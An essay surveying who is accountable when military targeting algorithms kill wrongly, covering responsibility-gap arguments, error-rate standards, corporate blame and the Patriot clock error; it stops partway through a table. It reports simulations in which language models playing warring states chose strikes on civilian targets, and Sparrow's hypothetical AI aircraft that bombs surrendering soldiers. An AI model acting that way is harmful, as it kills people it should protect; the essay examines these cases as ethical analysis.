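# Accountability of Developers for Algorithms in Military and Nuclear Command

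## Who builds military algorithms and what accountability means

Armed forces use software to detect threats, propose targets, guide weapons and support nuclear warning. Some of these programs follow rules that engineers wrote, and a growing number have learned their behaviour from data. Companies write much of the code, defence ministries buy it, and soldiers run it. When such a system contributes to a wrongful death, a court, a parliament or a bereaved family may want to know who is accountable and whether that includes the software's developers. According to one long-running argument, a machine that learns can do harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap. Lukas Filler disagrees in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, arguing that if a gap appears, an institution has created it deliberately or through neglect. It is hard to judge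 between these views without knowing who does what in building and using these systems.

### From data to strike

In a hypothetical case, software at an army headquarters misidentifies a lorry carrying irrigation pipe in a farming valley as a mobile rocket launcher and recommends striking it. The strike kills the driver and two passengers.

Years earlier, a data lead at the developer, a software company, buys aerial pictures of launchers and ordinary lorries. Nearly all were taken over desert, because those are the pictures the archives have. An annotation manager writes instructions for the workers who label the pictures, telling them to mark a long load under a tarpaulin as "launcher" when in doubt. A machine-learning engineer then trains a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its guesses match the labels. This makes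 the annotation manager's rule part of the program, though no line of code contains it.

The classifier gives each vehicle a score between 0 and 1, and the company's product lead has to decide how high a score should raise an alert. The product lead has test results for 1,000 launchers and 1,000 lorries, and picks a threshold of 0.80. At that threshold the program finds 950 of the launchers and wrongly flags 40 lorries, so about 96 per cent of its alerts are right. At 0.95 it would find only 700 launchers and wrongly flag 5 lorries.

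The valley, however, holds 20 launchers and 4,000 lorries. Even if the program does as well over farmland as it did in the test, it will flag 19 launchers and 160 lorries there, so roughly one alert in nine will be right. With a threshold of 0.95, it would flag 14 launchers and 20 lorries, and it would not flag the lorry with the pipes, which scored 0.87.

A second company, the integrator, builds the classifier into the army's targeting platform. Its interface designer replaces the score with a red symbol marked "high confidence" and adds a language model that drafts a short justification from phone traffic intercepted nearby. A procurement official at the ministry buys the platform because of the 96 per cent figure, without asking for a trial over farmland. A theatre commander orders its use in the valley. The operator, a targeting officer with thirty alerts waiting, reads the justification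 and approves the strike after eleven seconds, and a drone crew fires.

Real procurement splits the work in much the same way. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists US decision-support programmes from May 2024 to July 2025, several of which involve more than one company. Scale AI tuned Meta's Llama 3 model into a military planning tool called Defense Llama. Anthropic's Claude reached classified networks through Amazon's cloud and software from Palantir, a data-analysis company. A planning system called Thunderforge went to Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft together. The engineers who trained a model may never meet the engineers who connect it to a targeting screen or the officer who reads that screen.

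### Five kinds of system

How much a developer decides in advance depends on the kind of software. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) object to the word "AI" in these debates because a criticism of one type of system often doesn't apply to another. Some labels (fixed-rule program, trained classifier, language model) describe how a program produces its output. The labels "decision-support system" and "autonomous weapon system" describe what people use it for, so one product can have several labels.

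In a fixed-rule program, an engineer writes out each condition, such as sounding an alarm if a radar track exceeds a certain speed and does not answer an identification signal. Early decision-support software from the 1970s relied on hand-built decision trees of this sort. A wrong output can be traced to a rule someone wrote or to a situation the rules didn't cover. Sometimes the user, rather than the developer, writes the rule. Palantir, for example, advertises that users of its MetaConstellation platform can define their own triggers for alerts.

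Developers determine a trained classifier's rule by choosing the examples, the labels, the errors that training should penalise and often the threshold, rather than by writing the rule themselves. The targeting algorithm in the Cheongeom, an anti-tank missile made by the South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace, reportedly learned from more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this equals between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of footage, depending on the frame rate, and doubt that it is enough for a weapon. The comparison is a bit unfair, since well-chosen stills hold more variety than continuous footage, and they concede that the developers probably chose the frames with care. Still, it shows that a buyer can learn little from a large frame count in a brochure.

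A developer also decides what a learning program should aim for. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, the philosopher Thomas Simpson gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo chooses a 90 per cent chance of a narrow win over an 89 per cent chance of a crushing one, because its designers set it to maximise the probability of winning, regardless of the margin. Ignoring the margin hardly matters in Go, but Simpson argues that the choice of what to optimise is likely to matter a great deal in war.

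Language models generate text from patterns learned from large amounts of writing, and military staffs are adopting them to summarise intelligence, draft orders and suggest courses of action. The developer shapes the output through training data, later tuning and standing instructions, and the integrator shapes it further by choosing which model to use. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted as states at war. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, while Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. Those models are now old, and Drinkall does not claim that the figures predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The useful result is that the models differed. Drinkall concludes that selecting a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. The integrator or the ministry makes that choice before any officer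 uses the model.

A decision-support system analyses data or recommends an action while a human formally decides. The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israel Defense Forces have used to rank people as possible targets. Public knowledge of it comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. By those accounts, the system combines phone and messaging patterns, social-media connections and frequent changes of residence into a risk score for each person. Someone chose to include frequent moves as an input, and that choice affected the ranking before an officer saw a name.

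The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. International forums have no shared definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). An autonomous weapon need not be new or able to learn. Anti-radar missiles that select their own targets have existed for decades, and their designers and operators set the type of target and the limits of the search before launch.

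The line between AI that advises and AI that acts on its own is shifting. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that US targeting doctrine revised in April foresees systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor data and picks targets should count as a weapon system. It also reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely confuse the existing categories. The dispute over definitions matters for accountability because an investigator needs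 to know whether anyone made a decision at the moment of attack or whether the last human choice came hours or months before.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Being responsible for the driver's death can mean several things. The weakest is causal contribution, meaning that a person's act was one of the events that led to the death. Moral responsibility is stronger, and means that it is appropriate to blame the person (or to praise them, when the outcome is good). Liability is a legal duty to bear punishment or pay compensation.

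In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability much more narrowly than usual, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a superior, a court, an audit office or a parliament. It need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave it to parliament to put pressure on a minister.

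In the invented case, these do not always occur together. One labelling worker followed instructions and marked forty pictures of pipe lorries as launchers, without knowing what the pictures were for. That worker contributed to the deaths but did nothing to deserve blame. If the product lead had worked out that most alerts would be wrong wherever lorries far outnumber launchers, and kept quiet to avoid losing the sale, they would clearly deserve blame. But they would not be publicly accountable unless someone outside the company could question them, or liable unless the law gave the families a claim.

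The theatre commander, by contrast, can be held accountable while bearing little blame. Even if the commander asked the company for false-alarm rates and received misleading ones, a board of inquiry can still summon the commander, examine the decision and end the appointment. Filler cites the captain of a US Navy ship who loses her command after a negligent collision, although she was asleep in her cabin, and concludes that command and responsibility cannot be separated. The example may show only that a navy can hold the person in a post accountable without first settling how much that person is to blame.

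Liability usually requires a particular kind of fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) sets out the philosopher Joel Feinberg's three conditions for liability: the act caused the harm; the agent was at fault, because the act made harm inappropriately likely; and the harm that followed was of the sort the act had made likely. A low threshold makes strikes on the wrong vehicles more likely, so the deaths in the valley meet the third condition. If the product lead had also left the company's servers open to hackers, that would be a fault too, but it would not make the product lead liable for this strike. Some legal rules drop the fault condition. A statute could oblige the ministry to compensate the families even if every official had acted with care.

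### When blame is fair

Philosophers have traditionally held that a person deserves blame for an act only if they had control over it and knew what they were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides control into a causal connection with the outcome and the freedom to act otherwise. Its knowledge condition covers what a person could reasonably have known, so failing to look is a poor excuse for not knowing.

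A human can be part of the decision process and still fail both tests. Simpson imagines a ship's defence system that must hit 1,000 incoming targets within five seconds while an operator holds down a button to signal approval. The operator formally controls every shot but has no time to judge any of them. Simpson thinks it would be exploitative to hold her liable for mistakes, although a military might find it convenient. The targeting officer in the invented case has eleven seconds, which is enough to ask for another look at the lorry. But the officer has never seen the figure of one in nine, and cannot see the score because the interface designer removed it.

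Simpson concludes from such cases that a commander who uses an approved system as directed is not to blame for its bad recommendations, and that responsibility moves to those who authorised the system and regulate its use. Someone may even be responsible without anyone being blameworthy, if the expected good of using the system outweighed a risk to the innocent that was as low as the technology allowed. Filler is stricter with the commander, arguing that trusting an algorithm without questioning it is ethically like ordering fire on an unverified report. The disagreement depends largely on what the commander could have found out. Filler is surely right if a unit has the error rates for its own terrain and ignores them. But if the only figure available is a certified 96 per cent, most of the blame belongs with whoever produced that figure and whoever accepted it.

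Many people besides the operator may contribute to a system's failure. In the 1980s a computer-controlled radiation machine, the Therac-25, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. They thought it hard to blame a single person, since any one failure might not have been fatal without the others. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Blame is hard to apportion in such cases, but people can still be blamed, because many of those involved could have acted differently.

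Responsibility also includes the duties a person has before anything goes wrong. The computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn describes a programmer assigned to make an X-ray device move up and down a pole to a set height. The program worked, but one day a technician sent the device down to table level with a patient still underneath, and it crushed him. Gotterbarn objects that the programmer never considered who might be in the way. He thinks programmers too often treat responsibility as a matter of finding someone to blame, which teaches them to collect excuses (I was one of a team, the user did something odd), when their profession should oblige them to look for foreseeable harm in advance. The ethicist Kirsten Martin extends the duty to firms, arguing that a company that sells a system for a particular setting takes on an obligation to understand the decisions people make there. On that view,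 the developer of the launcher classifier should have told the ministry plainly that the developer had hardly any pictures of farmland, even if the lorry had never passed. Proposals for meaningful human control are also forward-looking, since they would give people enough understanding of a system and enough power over it to answer for what it does.

### What a log can do

After the strike, the army pulls the records, which show the classifier's version, the picture, the score of 0.87, the language model's text, and the officer's approval eleven seconds after the alert. Engineers call this traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system arrived at an output. Filler warns against confusing it with accountability, which requires a person who must answer for the consequences. He also argues, fairly, that people under fire have always made opaque decisions, based on fear and patchy memory,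 and that software may leave a better record.

A record is still useful only if someone has the power to act on it. Bovens makes the same point about open government, which supplies information without ensuring that any particular body will examine it. The officer in the valley answers to superiors and military courts, who can demand an explanation and punish a bad one. The product lead may answer only to an employer, who was pleased with the sale. The log also omits the most important fact about the product lead's role, which is why the threshold was set at 0.80. Investigators could learn the reason only if the company had written it down at the time and kept it, and if they had the authority to make the company hand it over.

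### Nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect a nuclear attack and to order or prevent the use of its own weapons. In the United States, only the President can authorise that use. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* lists five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, making decisions, directing forces and managing them. The equipment includes radars, infrared satellites, command posts on the ground and in aircraft, and communications links to bombers, submarines and missile silos. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 204 separate systems. Warning proceeds in four steps. Sensors detect an event, analysts and computers combine the data with other intelligence, officers check the event's validity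 on automated displays and by calling the sensor sites, and commanders assess whether an attack is under way. To guard against false alarms, the procedure is meant to draw on two sources that rely on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the President's decision. Well before that decision, software processes the sensor data and runs the displays that officers use to judge whether the event is real.

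## The argument that no one is responsible for an autonomous weapon

Several people in the hypothetical valley strike could have acted better. The philosophers who first described a responsibility gap were considering a harder case, in which everyone does their job properly and a machine still causes serious harm.

### Machines that go on learning

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), begins with ordinary machines, which users can control because a manual describes what they will do. Someone who burns their house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects that. Sometimes no one is responsible. For example, a technician on Earth might steer a vehicle across Mars by radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and lose it down a hole in a sandstorm.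 The technician has done nothing wrong, and society bears the cost.

Matthias then gives the vehicle a program that learns. The vehicle photographs the ground it crosses, records how hard the crossing was, and uses those records to steer when it meets similar-looking ground. One day it drives into a hole, though the operator never told it to go there. The programmer can truthfully say that the method was sound, the code was correct, and the vehicle relied on pictures it took after landing. Matthias makes the same point about a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. Because the lift learns by trial and error, its makers have to let it make some mistakes.

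On this account, programmers lose control in stages. An engineer who writes fixed rules can read them and correct mistakes. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large table of numbers, and its makers can find out what it will do only by testing it. If it also learns in use, those tests go out of date. In genetic programming, simulated evolution produces the code, so the engineer doesn't even write it. Matthias thinks that society can't do without such machines and that it would be unjust to blame people for what they couldn't control. He therefore calls for changes to moral practice and the law.

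The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning after delivery. The company in the valley case trained its launcher classifier once, before selling it. Nobody could have predicted that it would flag this particular lorry, but the company could have estimated how many lorries it would flag. Matthias anticipates this objection and replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors, so it can't settle who is responsible. That reply seems hasty, because we expect a drug company to know roughly how many patients will react badly to a pill, even though it can't tell which ones. In a footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky lift without advertising the dangers. He treats this as a separate issue, though it may be the main one for a company that sells weapons.

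### Sparrow's case against killer robots

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used a similar gap to argue against a whole class of weapons. He imagines an aircraft, under the control of a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for someone else. It might have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face one here. His argument runs as follows:

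1. An armed force may use a type of weapon only if it is possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It would be unfair to hold the programmer responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does.
3. It would be unfair to hold the commanding officer responsible.
4. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible.
5. So no armed force may use such a weapon.

Sparrow defends the need for a responsible person mainly as a matter of respect. If nobody answers for killing enemy soldiers, he says, we treat them like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. The need is also practical, because courts can't prosecute war crimes if nobody can identify the criminals. Sparrow accepts that wars contain accidents for which no one is responsible. He objects to weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to find a responsible person, and suggests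 that this is partly what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

He gives two reasons for excusing the programmer. If the developer warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes on the responsibility. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

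That seems to leave the commanding officer, but Sparrow thinks punishing the officer for the weapon's choice would be unjust. Although officers are already held responsible for artillery shells that land in the wrong place, a shell doesn't choose where to land. If a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does but don't determine it.

Sparrow argues that we can hold a machine responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment requires suffering. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but that would be punishment only if we could feel remorse when we learned we had picked the wrong robot. A machine that passed this test would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier. Sparrow doubts that any machine will pass. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently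 for their commanders to control them fully and are too immature to be responsible themselves.

The argument covers fewer weapons than the title suggests. Sparrow treats the autonomous weapons of 2007, including missiles that choose a target after reaching the area, like artillery. His objection concerns machines that act on reasons of their own and can revise them. An anti-radar missile can therefore count as autonomous under the US directive and still fall outside his objection.

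He also accepts that human approval of every attack would avoid the problem for a while. He expects armed forces to give it up, because combat is getting faster and an enemy can cut the radio links to a human supervisor. Warships have already reached that point, as in Simpson's example of the operator with the button. The philosopher Vincent Müller says in an interview with the Greek newspaper To Vima, *Τι είναι τα «δολοφονικά ρομπότ»;* (2026), that the crew may at best be able to cancel a shot. Sparrow sees a version of the problem even when a human fires. A fighter pilot may rely on software to label other aircraft as friend or foe, and someone deciding whether to launch a counter-strike against a missile attack may rely on software to identify what is coming.

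### Releasing a weapon that nobody can predict

Sparrow says it is fair to blame programmers only if they were negligent, and he assumes that careful programmers could still produce an unpredictable weapon. But releasing a weapon they know to be unpredictable may itself be negligent. Simpson and Müller (2016) make this reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, using Sparrow's own comparison between autonomous weapons and child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. The children may not be responsible for the killings they carried out, but Kony and his adult lieutenants plainly are.

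Simpson and Müller contrast this with the murder of James Bulger, a British toddler whom two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed in 1993. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it, perhaps no one was fully responsible. Kony, however, gave the children their weapons. Someone who gives a learner driver the car keys and stays at home is negligent too, even if the learner can almost drive. On this view, a weapon's near-independence does not excuse the people who chose to arm it.

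The reply works well when the machine is less competent than the soldiers it replaces, but is weaker if years of testing suggest that the machine makes fewer mistakes. Releasing the weapon might then be reasonable, even though it could still bomb a surrendering column.

Knowing that something might go wrong can't be enough to make developers responsible. Taddeo and Blanchard hold that people who knowingly gamble on a machine must answer for the result. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) object in *Responsibility Before Freedom* that a tourist knows muggings happen but isn't responsible for being mugged. The comparison is weak in one respect, because the tourist risks only their own safety and there is a mugger to blame, while a weapons company puts other people at risk without their consent. It still shows that blame for going ahead has to depend on how large the risk was, what precautions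 people took and what they hoped to gain.

A warning to the buyer doesn't always shift the blame from the developer. A commander can act on a warning that a classifier performs badly over farmland, but can do almost nothing with a warning that the system "may occasionally misidentify targets." The vague warning leaves the developer with most of the responsibility for omitting the specifics.

### How many mistakes are acceptable

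Engineers face this question with anything that might fail. Simpson and Müller give the example of a bridge. The authorities specify what it must withstand, such as vehicles of up to five tons and earthquakes of a certain strength. Simpson and Müller call this required reliability the bridge's tolerance level. If a seven-ton lorry brings the bridge down, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge meets the standard and collapses after rain of a kind expected once in 300 years, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because the money for a stronger bridge could have done more good elsewhere.

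With some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product meets its safety standard. Suppose regulators accept that the malaria drug mefloquine will make one patient in 1,000 hallucinate. When a patient hallucinates, the regulators can't tell whether the drug meets that standard until they count how many others have. Simpson and Müller say the manufacturer is responsible for the harm and may owe compensation, but doesn't deserve blame if the drug is worth having overall.

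They apply the same scheme to weapons. A government might permit a robot that attacks one civilian for every 100 combatants. Engineers would be to blame if they built it to a lower standard, officers if they used it outside its permitted conditions, and a government if it failed to regulate the robot at all. If everyone did their duty, no one would be to blame for the civilian's death. The launcher classifier, with roughly one correct alert in nine, would fall far short of the one-in-100 standard.

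There is an obvious complaint, which is that drivers choose to cross bridges and gain from them, while civilians never agreed to face the robot. Simpson and Müller answer it with some arithmetic, partly taken from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so we should expect 40 deaths. A government can choose among policies:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
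|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | none for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

F leads to fewer deaths than E, but it makes one million people five times less safe than they were so that others can be safer. Those people could reasonably object. G is also unequal, yet it makes everyone safer than before. H would be fairer than G if it were available.

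Simpson and Müller think robots that kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do would resemble G, because the attacking side's soldiers would face no risk and civilians on the other side would face less than before. An option like H is not available, because the robots inevitably protect one side's soldiers completely. Using the robots is permissible only if a civilian's risk of wrongful death is lower than when humans do all the fighting, and as low as the technology allows. Simpson and Müller expect robots to meet these conditions first in places with few civilians, such as under water or in air-to-air combat.

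Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reject this kind of reasoning. They say that an employee who makes fewer mistakes than colleagues gets no "moral discount" for doing something wrong. That is true of an employee who chooses to do wrong, but it less clearly applies to a defect nobody could have removed at a reasonable cost, which is the case Simpson and Müller have in mind.

A bigger difficulty is the comparison with r₁. Simpson and Müller admit that it is hard to tell whether robots would be safer for civilians, and that a country may be more willing to go to war if its weapons spare its own soldiers. If robots halve the risk to civilians in each war but their country suffers three times as many wars, those civilians are worse off. Someone also has to set the permitted error rate, publish it and check it. If a ministry keeps the figure secret, the dead civilian's family gets no more explanation than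 the relatives in Sparrow's example.

### Does the gap matter?

Other philosophers go further and deny that there is a serious problem. As Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke summarise them, Tigard (2021) argues that our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to deal with new technology, so no moral gap exists. Köhler (2020) compares autonomous machines to trained dogs, whose handlers are responsible for the dogs' actions, and regards the remaining hard cases as accidents. Königs (2022) finds it unclear whether or when gaps occur, and why they would matter morally. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command offers a way to decide who is responsible.

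Köhler's comparison explains why we don't usually worry about responsibility gaps when people use animals. Matthias can still object that handlers know a great deal about how dogs behave, while the makers of a learning machine may not know as much about how it will behave. Königs makes the more important point that if no one did anything wrong, it is hard to see why we should want someone to blame. Sparrow can reply that the dead were owed respect and their relatives an explanation. That is a good reason to insist that someone answer for the weapon's use, but it doesn't show that this person must be guilty.

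Some philosophers think the problem lies in people's reactions. Danaher (2016) describes a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody seems to deserve punishment. This gap could exist even if Königs is right that leaving a blameless person unpunished is not unjust. It could also have bad effects, for example if a military court convicted a junior officer to satisfy public anger.

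Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that there are four gaps with different causes: in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which is the duty to prevent harm. In the valley, one gap could close while another stayed open. A court might find the product lead culpable even though the integrator's engineers still couldn't explain the alert. The ministry might fully explain the strike to parliament while the annotation manager went on giving labellers the same bad instruction.

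Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke worry that such distinctions distract from the question of who is to blame. They hold the user responsible. In their view, a society lets people act freely because they can recognise other people's rights and be punished for violating them. Machines can do neither, so they have no right to act on their own. Someone who sets a machine to work lends it their own freedom to act and must answer for what it does. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke add that this would give companies a reason to make safer machines, because users would be blamed for what the machines did.

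This gives a simple answer for a private buyer who can choose another product, but it fits an army badly because the targeting officer in the valley didn't choose the software and never saw its error rate. The proposal makes more sense if "the user" means the ministry, since ministries decide what to buy and can demand tests. But then the developer has no apparent duty unless the ministry demands those tests.

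### Taking responsibility without being to blame

Paul Scharre, a former US soldier, once led a sniper team watching a group of Taliban fighters in Afghanistan. The fighters sent out a small girl, who spotted the team and reported its position by radio. Scharre recalls that nobody on the team suggested shooting her, although he believes the law would have allowed it. In *Mind the Gap*, Trystan Goetze (2022) asks who should be held responsible if an autonomous drone had killed her, or an innocent girl carrying a walkie-talkie.

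Goetze grants that perhaps no one would deserve blame, but argues that the drone's designers would still have duties to the victims. Goetze first describes a family dinner at which a child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin. Although the parents didn't do it, we expect them to apologise, check for burns and help clean up, and we would think badly of them if they only told the child off. Goetze also borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child who dashes into the road. The driver isn't at fault, yet we expect the driver to feel something that a bystander would not.

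Goetze calls the relation in these cases moral entanglement. It arises when someone's agency is so mixed up with another's behaviour that it is unclear where one ends and the other begins. The stronger the entanglement, the stronger the reasons to take responsibility. Computing professionals are entangled with their systems because they choose the training data, set the goals and decide when a system has learned enough. They are also well placed to foresee and correct harm. Goetze applies the same reasoning to the officers and politicians who put the drone into service.

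Taking responsibility, in this sense, means doing much of what a guilty person ought to do. After a wrongful strike, the engineers might apologise, explain what happened, help arrange compensation, and change both the system and how they build it. They might also conclude that they should drop their military contracts.

Goetze prefers this account to four others. Strict liability, which makes people pay for harm without proof of fault, is a legal device and doesn't establish how to judge them morally. Broader theories of moral responsibility don't explain why the developer in particular should answer for the harm. Professional codes can impose duties but don't show why those duties are fair. "Punishing" a program by retraining it doesn't help either, because this is more like retraining a dangerous dog than punishing a person. The criticism of professional codes seems harsh, because Goetze's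 own view also relies on the profession's special position and skills.

A grieving family may want medical bills paid, an explanation and a promise that it won't happen again, and an entangled engineer can help with all of these. But that may not satisfy the family, who may also want someone to suffer for what happened. That wish is natural, but no one owes them this if nobody did wrong. An apology is not a substitute for blame when somebody did. Someone therefore has to investigate whether the developer was blameless before Goetze's account applies. Otherwise a company that hid its test results could get credit for behaving well by announcing that it "takes responsibility".

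People might also agree in advance to answer for a weapon. Champagne and Tonkens propose that senior officers accept this responsibility as a condition of their rank. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call the arrangement scapegoating, because the officer may have done nothing wrong. But Sparrow's premise is only that we owe it to an enemy that someone "should accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible". An officer who freely accepts responsibility and has the power to refuse the weapon might meet the first of these conditions, even if a criminal conviction would be unfair. The acceptance is not very free, however, if the officer would lose a promotion by refusing the responsibility.

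In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz (2026) doubts that participants in the debate are asking the right questions. She traces "responsibility" to Latin words for pledging something in return, and takes it to involve a relation between people in which those affected by force count as human beings rather than data points. She argues that policy work on "responsible AI" concentrates on legal compliance and technical requirements, although a lawful act may still be wrong. She would rather ask whether current practice is likely to lead to a more violent future.

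The origin of a word can't settle our moral obligations, but her September 2026 essay identifies a real weakness in arguments about acceptable error rates, which is that they make it easy to treat a civilian as one unit in a percentage. Simpson and Müller have a partial defence, since they require a justification that each person at risk could accept. Schwarz's question about a more violent future is a stronger objection to their argument, because their calculation takes the amount of war as given.

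### Blaming a company or a ministry

The candidates for blame considered so far have mostly been individuals. The survey *Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap more strictly, as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories can assign to any person or group and the amount that our firm intuitions call for. If we can properly blame a company, there may be no gap even if none of its employees deserves blame. This goes beyond the problem of many hands, in which individuals may each deserve a small share of the blame.

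Philosophers such as Philip Pettit have shown how a group can reach a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose a developer will release a targeting program only if it is accurate enough and the buyer has received an adequate warning. Three managers vote on each point:

| Manager | Accurate enough? | Warning adequate? | Would release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | yes | no | no |
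| Legal | no | yes | no |
| Sales | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Under company rules, the votes on the two separate points decide the matter, so the company releases the program even though two of the three managers thought it shouldn't. Each manager may have judged the evidence honestly and followed the rules. If the program then kills people because the warning was inadequate, it seems reasonable to blame the company, which had the information and used a bad procedure.

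Individuals are often still to blame, such as whoever wrote the voting rule or the two managers who saw the result and kept quiet, and blaming the company should not protect them. But the rule may be decades old, and the managers may have had good reason to think their colleagues knew better.

Sparrow rules out punishing machines because they can't suffer. His test would also rule out punishing companies, which can suffer only through the people who own them or work for them. The better reason for treating companies and machines differently is that a company has people who can understand an accusation, answer it and change how the company works. Engineers can change a targeting program's behaviour by retraining it, without having to persuade it that it did wrong.

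Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that group blame can fall on members who did nothing wrong, and that spreading responsibility widely can leave no one accountable. The danger grows when the group is very large. Taylor (2021), whose view they discuss, treats the agents that make up the whole military-industrial complex as a group that might be responsible for killer robots. Unlike a company, the military-industrial complex has no common board, records or procedure for making decisions, so it is hard to know who could answer for it or change its conduct. A ministry is more like a company in this respect, although taxpayers pay its fines.

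Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, shares the worry that responsibility spreads out across designers, operators and policymakers. Chateigner's proposals include named people with defined duties, hostile audits using tests that developers haven't seen, and stricter conditions for riskier uses. After considering how these measures would have applied to eight documented cases between 1988 and 2025, Chateigner concludes that each addresses a known kind of failure but none is enough alone. Matching a safeguard to a failure in hindsight is easier than showing that people would have used it at the time. Naming someone also does little good if that person has no power. It would help if the head of engineering had the right, at the developer's release meeting, to stop the program until the buyer has a proper warning. If the head of engineering then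 signed the release without that warning, it would be fair to blame them.

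## What developers can foresee and control

A head of engineering who signs a release deserves blame only for what they knew about the program or could have found out. How much they could have found out depends on the kind of error.

A bug is a mistake in the code. A programmer who reads the code closely enough can find it before anyone uses the program, and can often work out exactly what it will do. A measured error rate, such as the launcher classifier's, gives less foresight, because the company can predict roughly how many mistakes to expect in similar conditions but not which ones. If the conditions change, as when a classifier trained on desert pictures is used on farmland, even that prediction may be worthless. The developer chose the tests, however, and so still knows what they left out.

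Engineers call a model robust if it behaves as expected in unusual or hostile conditions as well as ordinary ones. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that designing for robustness forces researchers to define what they expect of a model. These definitions also help investigators. If a company labels its product "tested over desert, in daylight", an investigator can check that claim, and the company has acknowledged that its testing was limited to those conditions.

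### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery protecting the Dhahran air base did not engage the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, traced the failure to a rounding error. GAO staff interviewed the officials who maintained the software and checked the Army's explanation against the program's instructions.

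A Patriot's radar first searches a wide stretch of sky. When it detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be next and sets a small region, called the range gate, around that point. The system then ignores everything outside the gate. If the object appears inside, the system treats it as a Scud and can fire. The prediction depends on the object's speed and on the time of the last detection.

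The Patriot's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the computer converted this count to seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The computer could hold only 24 binary digits, so it dropped the rest. GAO's figures imply an error of about 0.000000095 seconds for each tenth of a second. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths, the error had grown to 0.3433 seconds. At the speed GAO's figures imply, a Scud travels nearly 700 metres in that time.

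| Hours running | Error in calculated time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
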